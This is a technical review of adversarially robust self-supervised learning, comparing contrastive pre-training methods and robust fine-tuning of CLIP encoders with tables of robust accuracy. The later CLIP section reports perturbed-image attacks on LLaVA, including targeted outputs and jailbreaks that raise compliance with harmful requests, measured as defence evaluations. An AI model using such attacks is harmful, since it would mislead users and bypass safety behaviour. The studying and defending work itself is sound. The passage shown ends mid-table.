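A2A trains only on the worst case, because the attack changes both views to make them as dissimilar as possible. DS keeps the ordinary SimCLR loss and adds the A2A loss with equal weight. Qi and Shah describe another option, CLAE, which pairs a view with its own perturbed version and leaves out the second view.

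A2S and DS process clean and perturbed images in the same network. The two kinds of image have very different statistics, so mixing them distorts batch normalisation, the same problem that led Uesato and colleagues to process labelled and unlabelled images separately. Jiang and colleagues therefore gave the network separate batch-normalisation parameters for clean and perturbed views, and shared all the other weights between them. Anyone using the finished encoder has to choose one set of these parameters, and Jiang and colleagues normally chose the set for perturbed views.

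The separation was essential. After adversarial fine-tuning with labels, DS pre-trained with two sets had a robust accuracy of 52.8% under PGD, compared with 40.1% with one set. A2S reached 52.1% with two sets and 35.6% with one. The same fine-tuning from random weights gave 49.4%, so pre-training with a single set was worse than no pre-training.

### Three tests of a pretrained encoder

An encoder outputs features instead of classes, so researchers have to add a classifier before they can measure its robust accuracy. They add it in one of three ways.

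- **Standard linear test.** Freeze the encoder and train a linear classifier on its features, using clean labelled images.
- **Adversarial linear test.** Freeze the encoder and train the linear classifier on adversarial examples made with the labels. Kim and colleagues introduced this under the name robust linear evaluation.
- **Full adversarial fine-tuning.** Use the encoder only as a starting point, and adversarially train all the weights with labels.

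In each case, the final attack changes the pixels of test images to make the whole network (encoder and classifier) misclassify them.

A classifier that has never seen an attack can be robust if the encoder's features hardly move. Let $w_a$ and $w_b$ be the classifier's weights for the correct class and a wrong one, and let m be the amount by which the correct class leads. If no perturbation within the budget can move the features f(x) by more than a distance r, the wrong class cannot overtake as long as

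$$r\,\|w_a - w_b\| < m$$

Adversarial training of the classifier can improve on this by giving less weight to the features that the attack moves most, but it cannot change how far the attack moves them.

Neither RoCL nor ACL guarantees a small r. Both apply the contrastive loss to the projector's output, while the classifier uses the features before the projector. If a change in the features does not affect the projector's output, the loss does not penalise it, but it may still affect the classifier's output.

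### Results beside supervised adversarial training

Kim and colleagues tested RoCL on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, using 20-step PGD at 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised adversarial training | 81.6% | 44.5% |
| TRADES | 77.0% | 48.0% |
| RoCL, standard linear test | 83.7% | 40.3% |
| RoCL, adversarial linear test | 80.4% | 47.7% |
| RoCL, full adversarial fine-tuning | 80.3% | 40.8% |

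They concluded that RoCL is comparable to supervised methods, but their supervised results are rather low. In the original TRADES paper, a ResNet-18 reached 81.7% clean accuracy and 50.6% robust accuracy, also under 20-step PGD. RoCL also lost its advantage over plain adversarial training on the larger ResNet-50, where it scored 45.3% in the adversarial linear test, compared with 46.8% for supervised training.

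Full fine-tuning surprisingly did worse here than supervised training from random weights. Fine-tuning reached 49.7% when Kim and colleagues kept a contrastive loss.

A year later, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?*, compared RoCL, ACL and supervised adversarial training under the same conditions and added AutoAttack to the tests. They were introducing a rival method, so they had an interest in the result, but that should not affect the comparison between the older methods. For the supervised rows, they trained an encoder adversarially with labels and then tested it the same way. All figures are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

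| Test | Pre-training | Clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard linear | supervised | 79.8% | 44.4% | 42.2% |
| | RoCL | 79.9% | 39.5% | 28.4% |
| | ACL | 77.9% | 42.9% | 39.1% |
| Adversarial linear | supervised | 79.1% | 46.8% | – |
| | RoCL | 77.3% | 43.1% | – |
| | ACL | 77.7% | 45.4% | – |
| Full fine-tuning | supervised | 79.9% | 49.9% | 46.2% |
| | RoCL | 81.0% | 51.4% | 47.9% |
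| | ACL | 82.2% | 52.8% | 49.3% |

In the standard linear test, RoCL is 5 points behind supervised training under PGD and 14 points behind under AutoAttack. Kim and colleagues checked their result by raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100, which lowered it by only half a point, but the extra steps did not find the adversarial examples that AutoAttack found. Switching from PGD to AutoAttack lowers ACL's figure by less than 4 points, a much smaller drop than RoCL's.

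PGD's weakness against RoCL casts doubt on another of Kim and colleagues' claims, that RoCL is much more robust than supervised training to types of attack it has not been trained on. Under ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 0.5, RoCL kept 63.8% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for supervised adversarial training. At half that budget, RoCL kept 66.4% and the supervised network kept 72.3%. Doubling the budget barely lowered RoCL's accuracy, probably because the attack failed to use the extra budget.

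On CIFAR-100, the order under AutoAttack in the standard linear test is again supervised training (19.5%), ACL (16.3%) and RoCL (8.7%). Later methods try to close the gap by changing the strong distortions, handling negatives that belong to the same class, or splitting the training into two stages.

Label-free training did better when the classifier had a different task. Fan and colleagues took the encoders trained on CIFAR-10 images and fitted linear classifiers for STL-10, another set of photographs. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 25.3% with the ACL encoder, 22.3% with the supervised encoder and 18.7% with the RoCL encoder. The supervised encoder may have done worse than ACL's because it had learned features specific to the CIFAR-10 classes.

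### Which test shows what pre-training contributed

In Fan and colleagues' table, supervised pre-training is best in the standard linear test and worst after full fine-tuning. RoCL scores 14 points below it in the linear test but almost 2 points above it after full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning therefore cannot measure the robustness that the encoder had beforehand.

Jiang and colleagues' results show this more directly, because their DS encoder can run with either set of batch-normalisation parameters while all its other weights stay the same. The figures are robust accuracies under PGD.

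| Test | Parameters for clean views | Parameters for perturbed views |
|---|---|---|
| Standard linear | 0.2% | 30.3% |
| Adversarial linear | 0.3% | 44.2% |
| Full fine-tuning | 52.4% | 52.8% |

With the parameters for clean views, the encoder has almost no robustness, but full fine-tuning brings it to within half a point of the other version. Ordinary SimCLR pre-training, without any attack, also gave 50.0% after the same fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning shows whether an encoder is a good starting point for supervised adversarial training, which is useful to know, but not whether the encoder itself is robust.

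In the standard linear test, any robustness must come from pre-training, because the encoder is frozen and the classifier has seen no adversarial examples. The adversarial linear test also requires a robust encoder, as the 0.3% in the table shows, but part of its result (14 points for ACL) comes from training the classifier on labelled adversarial examples.

The standard test also has a weakness, because its results seem to depend on how the linear classifier is trained. Jiang and colleagues measured 30.3% for ACL, while Fan and colleagues measured 42.9%, a difference large enough to change whether ACL or RoCL looks better. In the adversarial linear test, the two groups' figures for ACL are only about a point apart. Differences in the PGD attack could also contribute, so results in the standard test are comparable only when one group has measured all the encoders with the same classifier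 training and attack.

### The value of a good starting point

A user with labels may care only about the final network, even if fine-tuning hides where its robustness came from. Starting from ACL pretraining raised a ResNet-18's robust accuracy under PGD from 49.4% to 52.8%, and its clean accuracy from 79.9% to 82.2%. On a much larger network, robust accuracy rose by 1.3 points. The pretrained network also trained faster, reaching 47.4% robust accuracy after one pass through the data. Training from random weights took 74 more passes to reach that level.

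The benefit is greatest when labels are scarce. Jiang and colleagues combined ACL with pseudo-labels in three steps.

1. Pre-train with ACL on all the images, without labels.
2. Fine-tune the encoder on the few labelled images by ordinary training, and use it to predict labels for all the others.
3. Start again from the ACL weights and run adversarial training on the labelled and pseudo-labelled images together.

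They compared this with UAT++, the pseudo-label method of Uesato and colleagues, which starts from random weights. The attack on CIFAR-10 was again PGD.

| Share of labels | Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | UAT++ | 70.8% | 50.4% |
| 10% | with ACL | 76.7% | 51.1% |
| 1% | UAT++ | 41.9% | 30.5% |
| 1% | with ACL | 75.7% | 50.7% |

With 1% of the labels, ACL pre-training added 20 points of robust accuracy. Most of the gain came from better pseudo-labels, of which 86.7% were correct with ACL and 37.7% without. The 62% error rate without ACL is higher than any Uesato and colleagues tested in their experiments with wrong labels, and the result supports the view that label quality becomes a serious limit when labels are very scarce.

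This experiment does not show that the pre-training had to be adversarial. The second step needs only clean accuracy, and ordinary SimCLR also learns features that let a classifier become accurate with a few labels. Jiang and colleagues compared ACL with Selfie, an older self-supervised task that led to 46.8% correct pseudo-labels, but they did not report the same test for SimCLR.

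## Conflicts inside adversarial contrastive learning, and proposed remedies

An encoder trained with ACL is less robust than one trained adversarially with labels. Fan and colleagues measured a gap of 3 points under AutoAttack, and Luo, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, measured almost 9. Without adversarial training, self-supervised and supervised networks differ by less than one point of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, so most of the gap must come from combining self-supervised and adversarial training. Unless noted otherwise, the figures are for the standard linear test with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

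### Image distortions that are too strong

Contrastive learning needs strong distortions because the encoder could match two nearly identical views of an image by superficial details. Strong distortions also make views of different cats, for example, start to overlap, so matching views also groups cats together. Supervised adversarial training uses much milder distortions, usually a small shift and mirroring.

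Luo and colleagues found that strong distortions reduce robustness because they make the training images unlike the test images. The maximum mean discrepancy, a standard measure of the distance between datasets, was six times as large with SimCLR's distortions as with the milder changes. An encoder that is robust on small, recoloured crops may not be robust on whole pictures.

Strong distortions can also make images from different classes almost identical. If two images differ by no more than 16/255 in any pixel value, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can turn both into the same picture, and no classifier can then classify both correctly. CIFAR-10 images from different classes stay further apart than this under mild distortions. But a small crop can fall on a completely black or white area, which looks the same whatever the class.

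Distortions of intermediate strength only partly close the gap with supervised adversarial training. Luo and colleagues measured the strength of all the distortions on a single scale s, from 0 (only mirroring) to 1 (SimCLR's usual distortions, where a crop may keep as little as a tenth of the image). ACL had 37.6% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at s = 1 and 41.8% at s = 0.5, compared with 46.2% for supervised adversarial training.

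Their method, DynACL, starts with strong distortions and weakens them during training:

$$s(t) = 1 - \left\lfloor \frac{t}{K} \right\rfloor \frac{K}{T}$$

Here t is the current pass through the data, T is the total number of passes and K is the number of passes between changes. With T = 1,000 and K = 50, s falls by 0.05 every 50 passes. The encoder learns its features early and then adapts to images like those in the test set. DynACL also shifts weight from the clean contrastive loss to the adversarial one. The two losses start with equal weight, and by the end the clean loss has a little over a third of its original weight.

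An extended version, DynACL++, adds a short final stage. It clusters the training images with k-means, using features from the encoder's clean-view parameters, and treats the cluster numbers as pseudo-labels. It then trains a linear classifier on these labels before running TRADES on the whole network for about 25 passes.

| Method | AutoAttack | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ACL | 37.6% | 79.3% |
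| ACL with the clustering stage | 43.2% | 77.4% |
| DynACL | 45.0% | 77.4% |
| DynACL++ | 46.5% | 79.8% |

The gains from the two changes partly overlap, since they add 5.6 and 7.4 points separately but only 8.8 together. DynACL also showed no robust overfitting. Its robust accuracy kept rising through 2,000 passes, while supervised adversarial training lost 12 points after about the hundredth pass.

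However, weakening the distortions can reduce accuracy on damaged images and on a different dataset. *Enhancing Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Adversarial Invariant Regularization* (2023) compared the two encoders on CIFAR-10 images with ordinary damage such as noise and blur. At the mildest level of damage, DynACL's accuracy was 73.9% and ACL's was 76.6%. With a new linear classifier for CIFAR-100, DynACL's clean accuracy was 27.7% and ACL's was 32.6%. Training on nearly undistorted images probably makes the encoder fit CIFAR-10 too closely.

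The same paper proposes a penalty, called AIR, that makes the features depend less on the distortion. AIR measures how similar the perturbed view is to the original image and to the clean view under two random distortions, and penalises any difference between the results for the two distortions. It raised DynACL's clean accuracy from 75.4% to 78.1% but its robust accuracy by only 0.1 points, while ACL's robust accuracy rose by 1.5 points. The reported standard deviations are below 0.1, but they come from repeating only the fine-tuning, so they leave out variation between pre-training runs.

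### Robustness lost between pre-training and fine-tuning

Contrastive pre-training teaches an encoder to tell individual images apart, but a classifier has to tell classes apart. Fan and colleagues argued that an encoder can lose robustness when the task changes, even if the images stay the same. Their method, AdvCL, makes three changes to adversarial contrastive learning:

- The attack perturbs the original image instead of a distorted view. The result joins the two clean distorted views as a third view.
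- A fourth view contains only the fine detail of the image, because attackers mostly alter this detail. A Fourier transform splits the image into coarse and fine patterns, and a filter removes the coarse ones.
- A separate encoder, trained on ImageNet without labels, provides features for k-means clustering. AdvCL then runs adversarial training on the cluster numbers alongside the contrastive loss. It uses five clusterings at once, with 2 to 500 clusters.

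Fan and colleagues tested these parts under 20-step PGD:

| Version of AdvCL | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Attack on both distorted views | 42.5% |
| Attack on the original image | 50.2% |
| Attack on the original image, with the fine-detail view (full AdvCL) | 50.5% |
| Full AdvCL without cluster labels | 48.9% |

Nearly all the improvement comes from attacking the undistorted image, which brings the training images closer to the test images, so the result fits Luo and colleagues' explanation better than the one based on the change of task. The cluster labels, which address the change of task directly, add 1.6 points. The labels helped ACL more in DynACL's final stage, but that stage also replaces the contrastive loss with TRADES.

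It is unclear how much AdvCL depends on ImageNet. When Fan and colleagues took the clusters from an encoder trained only on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under PGD was almost unchanged at 50.1%, and clean accuracy was 80.3%. When Luo and colleagues made the same substitution, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 42.6% to 37.5%, and clean accuracy was 73.2%. The attack cannot explain the seven-point difference in clean accuracy, so the two groups must have trained the encoder differently.

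### Positives and negatives that pull in opposite directions

The contrastive attack moves a view of one image towards views of other images. If a perturbed view of a cat ends up next to a truck, the loss pulls the clean cat towards that view, and so towards the truck, while also pushing the cat away from the truck. Yu, Lou and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Asymmetric InfoNCE*, call this identity confusion and propose two remedies.

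One remedy is to let the clean view move less than the perturbed one. Yu and colleagues split the similarity between their outputs, z and $z_{\text{adv}}$, into two parts:

$$\mathrm{sim}^\alpha(z, z_{\text{adv}}) = \alpha\,\mathrm{sim}(z, \bar z_{\text{adv}}) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{sim}(\bar z, z_{\text{adv}})$$

A bar marks an output that the training step treats as constant. Both parts have the same value, so α changes only how far each view moves. At α = 0.5, the two views move equally. Below that, the perturbed view moves more than the clean one. Values between about 0.2 and 0.5 worked best. At α = 1, only the clean views moved, and the encoder collapsed, giving every image the same output. Yu and colleagues start with a low α and raise it towards 0.5 as the perturbed views come closer to their originals.

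The other remedy pushes perturbed views away from the images they have come to resemble, by giving each negative pair more weight the more similar it is. This creates a new problem, because the most similar negatives often belong to the same class. In a batch of 512 CIFAR-10 images, about 50 share the class of any given image, and pushing them away harms the features. The method corrects for this without labels. If a share π of all images belongs to the same class, the distribution of true negatives is

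$$p^- = \frac{p - \pi\, p^+}{1-\pi}$$

where p is the distribution of all images and $p^+$ that of the same class. The batch gives an estimate of p, and the image's own views stand in for $p^+$. The true π is unknown without labels, so the user has to choose it.

Together, the two remedies raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 39.0% to 43.0% for RoCL and from 51.0% to 52.7% for AdvCL. Clean accuracy rose by almost 2 points for both. Letting the clean view move less, on its own, raised RoCL's clean accuracy by 3.8 points and its robust accuracy by 2.5. In a simplified model, a fixed α below 0.5 raised clean accuracy from 78.9% to 81.3% but left robust accuracy unchanged. Raising α during training in the same model added about one point of robust accuracy but only half a point of clean accuracy.

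The size of the robustness gain is uncertain because these results use PGD. In Fan and colleagues' tests, switching from PGD to AutoAttack lowered the measured robustness of RoCL by 11 points and AdvCL by 8, which is more than either method gained from the new loss.

### Learning the features first and the robustness second

Contrastive learning and adversarial training work best with different settings, so a method that does both at once has to compromise. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proposed DeACL, a method that separates the two, in *Decoupled Adversarial Contrastive Learning for Self-supervised Adversarial Robustness*.

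1. Train an encoder by ordinary SimCLR, without any attack.
2. Pass every image x through this encoder and keep the resulting feature vector z as a target.
3. Train a second encoder f, starting from the first one's weights, to minimise

$$d\big(f(x), z\big) + 2\, d\big(f(x_{\text{adv}}), f(x)\big)$$

Here d decreases as the cosine similarity between two vectors rises. A five-step PGD attack chooses $x_{\text{adv}}$ to move the features as far from z as possible. The first term preserves the clean encoder's features, and the second is a smoothness loss. The overall loss has the same structure as TRADES, with feature vectors in place of labels. It also resembles robust self-training, where an ordinary classifier provides the targets for adversarial training.

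Separating the stages saves time. If contrastive learning needs 10 times as many passes as supervised training, and the attack makes each pass 7 times slower, doing both at once takes 70 times as long as supervised training, while doing one after the other takes about 17 times as long. DeACL took 0.45 days on one graphics card, compared with 2.65 days for ACL and the equivalent of 12.6 days for AdvCL.

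DeACL reached 45.3% under AutoAttack, with 80.2% clean accuracy. To see which settings mattered, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues put the usual choices of contrastive learning back into the second stage, one at a time:

| Change to the second stage | AutoAttack |
|---|---|
| None | 45.3% |
| Projector added | 42.5% |
| Weight decay lowered from 0.0005 to 0.000001 | 34.8% |
| Negatives added to the loss | 34.2% |
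| Strong distortions | 6.9% |

Weight decay limits overfitting by keeping the network's weights small. RoCL and ACL both use the low value, so part of their gap to supervised training may come from this setting and not from the contrastive loss. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues could have tested this by retraining the older methods with the higher value, but they did not. Strong distortions did by far the most damage, which agrees with DynACL's results.

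DeACL became a common choice. *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks* (2024) used it as its defence, partly because it can start from an existing encoder and needs much less computation than training from scratch.

### Training on a selected part of the images

Adversarial contrastive methods normally attack every image in every pass, which becomes too slow on large datasets. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Robustness-Aware Coreset Selection*, train on a small subset chosen without labels. They look for the subset that gives the most stable encoder, measured by how far an attack can move the encoder's outputs on a small set of held-out images. Trying every subset is impossible, so they build the subset step by step.

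1. Divide the training images into batches and compute the gradient of the ACL loss for each.
2. Compute the gradient of the attack's effect on the held-out images.
3. Add the batch whose gradient agrees best with this one, because training on that batch should also make the encoder more stable.
4. Take a trial training step with that batch, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the subset is large enough.

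Training uses all the images for the first 100 passes, then a new subset every 20 passes. To reduce the computation needed for selection, the method calculates gradients only for the projector and uses a shorter attack. With subsets of 5% to 20%, pre-training was up to about four times as fast. Robust accuracy fell only slightly with the 20% subset and was always higher than with a random subset of the same size. Xu and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the quality of the chosen subset, but the shortfall it permits grows with the number of selected images, so it guarantees little in practice.

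They then applied ACL to ImageNet, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, with a larger network. Training took 112 hours on four graphics cards, compared with an estimated 650 for the full dataset. They then fitted CIFAR-10 classifiers to the encoders and measured accuracy under AutoAttack:

| Pre-training on ImageNet | Standard linear test | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, no attack | 0.0% | 49.7% |
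| ACL, random subset | 15.9% | 50.1% |
| ACL, selected subset | 22.5% | 52.2% |

Nobody trained on the full dataset, so the loss from using a subset is unknown at this scale. The frozen encoder was also not especially robust on CIFAR-10, despite the additional images. A DynACL encoder with a smaller network, trained on only the 50,000 images of CIFAR-100, reached 25.2% in the same kind of test.

### The methods side by side

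The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in the three tests of a pretrained encoder. The last column is clean accuracy in the standard linear test.

| Method | Standard linear | Adversarial linear | Full fine-tuning | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised adversarial training | 46.2% | 47.0% | 49.0% | 84.4% |
| RoCL | 26.1% | 29.7% | 45.0% | 77.9% |
| ACL | 37.6% | 40.9% | 49.5% | 79.3% |
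| AdvCL, clusters from CIFAR-10 | 37.5% | 37.3% | 48.6% | 73.2% |
| AdvCL, clusters from ImageNet | 42.6% | 42.5% | 50.0% | 80.9% |
| DeACL | 45.3% | – | 50.4% | 80.2% |
| DynACL | 45.0% | 45.7% | 50.5% | 77.4% |
| DynACL++ | 46.5% | 48.0% | 50.3% | 79.8% |
| DynACL++ with AIR | 47.0% | 48.2% | 50.7% | 81.8% |

Most rows come from Luo and colleagues, and the AIR result follows their fine-tuning procedure. The DeACL row follows Fan and colleagues' procedure, under which ACL scores 39.1% in the standard linear test instead of 37.6%, so a difference of one or two points between DeACL and DynACL has no clear meaning. The table omits the asymmetric loss because its main results use PGD. It also omits coreset selection, because that method speeds up other methods and its main ImageNet results use a different network.

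### Few labels and many unlabelled images

In 2021, Gowal, Huang and colleagues proposed BYORL for datasets with few labels and many unlabelled images. It builds on BYOL, a self-supervised method without negatives, in which one network learns to predict the output of a slowly changing copy of itself for another view of the same image. According to Qi and Shah, BYORL uses PGD to perturb one view so that this prediction fails, and trains on the adversarial loss alone, whereas RoCL and ACL add a clean loss. Because BYORL uses no negatives, its loss never pushes images of the same class apart.

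But removing the negatives does not necessarily improve robustness. When Zhang, Zhang and colleagues used BYOL for DeACL's first stage, robust accuracy was 44.1%, compared with 45.3% for SimCLR and 46.3% for MoCo v2, both of which use negatives. This comparison used BYOL only as a source of clean targets, so it doesn't show how BYORL's own attack performs.

Luo and colleagues tested DynACL++ with few labels and used the resulting encoder to predict the missing labels. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 48.6% with 10% of the CIFAR-10 labels and 47.0% with 1%, or 500 images. Supervised training with all the labels reached 49.0% after full fine-tuning, about two points higher than DynACL++ with 1%.

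### How much of the gap remains

Luo and colleagues describe DynACL++ as the first self-supervised method to outperform supervised adversarial training, because it scored 46.5% against 46.2%. That claim depends on the supervised baseline. Fan and colleagues measured only 42.2% for a supervised encoder, and their AdvCL had already beaten it by a fraction of a point. Luo and colleagues' own supervised network reached 49.0% after full fine-tuning, higher than any label-free encoder in either linear test. TRADES is also a stronger baseline than plain adversarial training. Under PGD, Yu and colleagues measured 53.3% for TRADES, 47.4% for plain adversarial training and 52.7% for their best encoder in the standard linear test.

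On CIFAR-100, even plain supervised adversarial training still does better, with 23.3% accuracy under AutoAttack compared with 20.1% for DynACL++ and 20.6% with AIR. Clustering may help less there because a hundred classes are harder to recover without labels.

The order is reversed on STL-10, which has 5,000 labelled training images and 100,000 unlabelled ones. DynACL++ scored 47.2% with its encoder frozen, while the supervised network scored 29.2%, probably because it could learn only from the labelled images. Full fine-tuning on those labels lowered DynACL++ to 41.8%.

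These measurements date from 2021 to 2023, and the gap may have changed since. They also come mostly from small networks trained on small datasets, whereas the strongest supervised networks were trained on hundreds of millions of generated images.

Masked-image pre-training, in which a network reconstructs hidden parts of a picture, could provide another starting point. In 2022, Qi and Shah described two adversarial versions for vision transformers. ADIOS trains a second network to choose which parts to hide, and AdPE perturbs the information about where each part belongs. Both make reconstruction harder so that the network learns more useful features, but they don't perturb pixel values, so they don't directly train the network to resist the attacks in AutoAttack.

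## Making a pretrained encoder robust without labels

Many systems now use a large encoder that someone else has trained. A common choice is CLIP, which was trained on 400 million images and their captions. CLIP has an image encoder φ and a text encoder ψ, which turn images and captions into vectors in the same space. Training with a contrastive loss moved each image's vector closer to the vector of its own caption and away from those of other captions.

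CLIP can classify images into classes it was never specifically trained on, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a caption such as "a photo of a cat" for each class, and CLIP picks the class whose caption has the highest cosine similarity to the image. Vision-language models such as LLaVA and OpenFlamingo connect CLIP's image encoder to a language model to describe pictures and answer questions about them.

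In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) found that CLIP's average zero-shot accuracy on 13 datasets fell from 73.1% to 0.0% under attack at 2/255. Fine-tuning the encoder adversarially takes far less compute than training a new one, but it also changes the features. LLaVA's language model was trained on CLIP's original features, so altered ones may cause errors. A useful method therefore has to add robustness while keeping the features of clean images almost the same.

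### TeCoA: fine-tuning with class names

The first method of this kind, TeCoA (Mao and colleagues, 2023), applies ordinary adversarial training to CLIP's zero-shot classifier. It uses the labelled photographs of ImageNet and writes a caption $t_k$ for each of the thousand classes. For an image with label y, the loss on a perturbed version z is

$$L_{\text{TeCoA}} = -\log\frac{e^{\cos(\phi(z),\,\psi(t_y))}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(\phi(z),\,\psi(t_k))}}$$

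Training changes only the image encoder and keeps the text encoder frozen.

The argument for using class names is that the training attack then matches the test attack. An attack on a zero-shot classifier also moves the image away from the right caption and towards a wrong one.

Schlarmann and colleagues see two problems with TeCoA's loss. First, it involves only the captions of ImageNet's classes, so fine-tuning can distort the features that distinguish other things, such as models of car. Second, it uses cosine similarity, which ignores the length of a vector. Fine-tuning can therefore stretch or shrink the image vectors arbitrarily without changing the loss, but vision-language models use these vectors without normalising their length.

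### FARE: returning the original features

Schlarmann and colleagues' own method, FARE, keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, $\phi_{\text{org}}$, and minimises

$$L_{\text{FARE}} = \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \big\|\phi(z) - \phi_{\text{org}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

For each image x, training works as follows.

1. Pass the clean image through the frozen encoder and keep the resulting vector as the target.
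2. Use PGD to find a perturbed image whose vector in the current encoder is as far from the target as possible.
3. Update the current encoder to bring that vector back to the target.

The target replaces the label in both the attack and the training. It comes from the image alone, so FARE needs no captions or text encoder either. The encoder cannot collapse to a single output because the targets differ between images. DeACL distils a clean encoder in a similar way but compares only the directions of the vectors. FARE's squared distance also preserves their length.

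The clean image is itself one of the allowed choices of z. A low loss therefore means that the new encoder also gives clean images nearly their original vectors, and Schlarmann and colleagues proved that this preserves zero-shot classification. For any caption t, the cosine similarity changes by at most

$$\min\left(\frac{2}{\|\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\|},\; \frac{2}{\|\phi(x)\|}\right)\,\big\|\phi(x) - \phi_{\text{org}}(x)\big\|$$

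If the original vector has length 10 and the new one lies within 0.5 of it, no similarity changes by more than 0.1. The same bound holds for the vector of a perturbed image, so an attack cannot change the predicted class if its similarity exceeds every other class's by more than twice the bound.

In practice, the vectors would have to stay much closer than in this example. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen, 2025) reports an average similarity of only 0.285 between ImageNet pictures and the captions of their correct classes, so a lead of 0.2 must be rare.

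### Zero-shot accuracy after fine-tuning

Schlarmann and colleagues used both methods to fine-tune CLIP's ViT-L/14, a large vision transformer, on ImageNet, leaving out the labels for FARE. They made two passes through the data with ten PGD steps per image, which took about 0.2% of the computation of CLIP's original training. The table gives average accuracy on the 13 zero-shot datasets, using the first two attacks of AutoAttack.

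| Encoder | Training budget | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | – | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 2/255 | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE | 2/255 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE | 4/255 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

FARE lowers clean accuracy by about 7 points less than TeCoA does at either training budget. On ImageNet itself, TeCoA is better because it was trained with the labels. When both are trained at 4/255 and attacked at the same budget, TeCoA's accuracy there is 44.3% and FARE's is 33.3%. The results on other datasets fit the claim that TeCoA overfits to ImageNet's classes. On a dataset of car models, clean accuracy fell from 77.9% to 37.9% with TeCoA and to 63.8% with FARE.

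FARE also reduced clean accuracy on the satellite images of EuroSAT, from 62.6% to 18.3%, slightly lower than with TeCoA. The loss keeps the features close to those of the original encoder only on the fine-tuning images, which come from ImageNet and are mostly ordinary photographs.

FARE's half-point lead at 4/255 comes almost entirely from one dataset, PCAM, where the task is to detect cancer in tissue samples. With two classes, guessing gives about 50%. FARE scored 50.0% on clean PCAM images and 50.2% at both attack budgets. An encoder that gave nearly every image the same answer would score similarly, and would be hard to attack but useless. Without PCAM, FARE averages 31.0% and TeCoA 30.9% at 4/255, while FARE still leads by more than 3 points at 2/255.

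### Effects on vision-language models

Schlarmann and colleagues tested the encoders inside vision-language models by replacing the one in LLaVA-1.5 and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. For each task, they altered 500 images with a series of gradient attacks meant to steer the model away from the correct captions or answers. They scored the captions with CIDEr, which measures agreement with captions written by people, and took the questions from VQAv2, a standard dataset of questions about photographs.

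| Encoder in LLaVA | Captions, clean | Captions, 4/255 | Questions, clean | Questions, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 98.4 | 30.3 | 66.9% | 21.8% |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 109.9 | 31.0 | 71.7% | 23.0% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 88.3 | 35.3 | 63.2% | 31.7% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3% | 30.5% |

FARE keeps much more of LLaVA's ordinary performance and is usually more robust. But even the best encoder loses more than half of its caption score under attack.

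The defence works better against an attacker who wants one particular output. Schlarmann and colleagues chose six target texts, such as advice to sell one's stocks, and tried to make LLaVA produce each of them for 25 images. All the attacks succeeded with the original CLIP, even at 2/255. None succeeded at either budget when CLIP had been trained with either method at 4/255. They ran each attack for 10,000 steps because it succeeded much less often with only 500.

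LLaVA also scored lower with robust encoders when there was no attack. On POPE, a test of whether a model reports objects that are not in the picture, it scored 84.5 with the original encoder, 76.3 with the FARE encoder trained at 4/255 and 72.2 with the corresponding TeCoA encoder. On science questions with pictures, its accuracy was 64.5%, 62.3% and 59.9% respectively.

FARE only partly protects against jailbreaks, in which a perturbed image makes the model comply with harmful requests. Without an attack, LLaVA complied with 12 of 40 harmful requests with the original encoder and 13 with FARE. Attacks with a budget of 16/255 raised these numbers to 24 and 15, and a budget of 64/255 raised them to 36 and 23. Schlarmann and colleagues call this test preliminary, and a stronger attack might reduce the difference.

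### LEAF: a robust text encoder

FARE protects only the image encoder, and an attacker can also change the text. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, applied the same loss to CLIP's text encoder. Their method, LEAF, trains the encoder to map a misspelt sentence to the vector that the frozen original encoder produces for the correctly spelt version. Training requires sentences, but no labels or images.

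Text has no small continuous changes, so LEAF limits the number of characters that the attacker may insert, delete or replace. During training, the attack changes a single character:

1. Pick 50 random positions in the sentence and try a space at each.
2. Keep the position where the space moves the sentence's vector furthest from its target.
3. Try 50 random characters at that position and keep the most harmful one.

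Because the number of trials is fixed, LEAF can attack a whole batch of sentences at once. A batch of 128 took about 3 seconds, compared with 118 seconds for Charmer, a more thorough attack. Training with LEAF gave robust accuracy less than half a point lower than training with Charmer. LEAF must not create new English words, since these could change what the sentence means. Without this rule, fine-tuning noticeably reduced accuracy on images.

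The next table combines ordinary and robust encoders for ViT-L/14. The image test uses ImageNet at 2/255 under the first two AutoAttack attacks. In the text test, CLIP sorts news items into topics after Charmer has changed one character.

| Robust encoders | Images, clean | Images, attacked | News, clean | News, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.4% | 0.0% | 74.4% | 44.7% |
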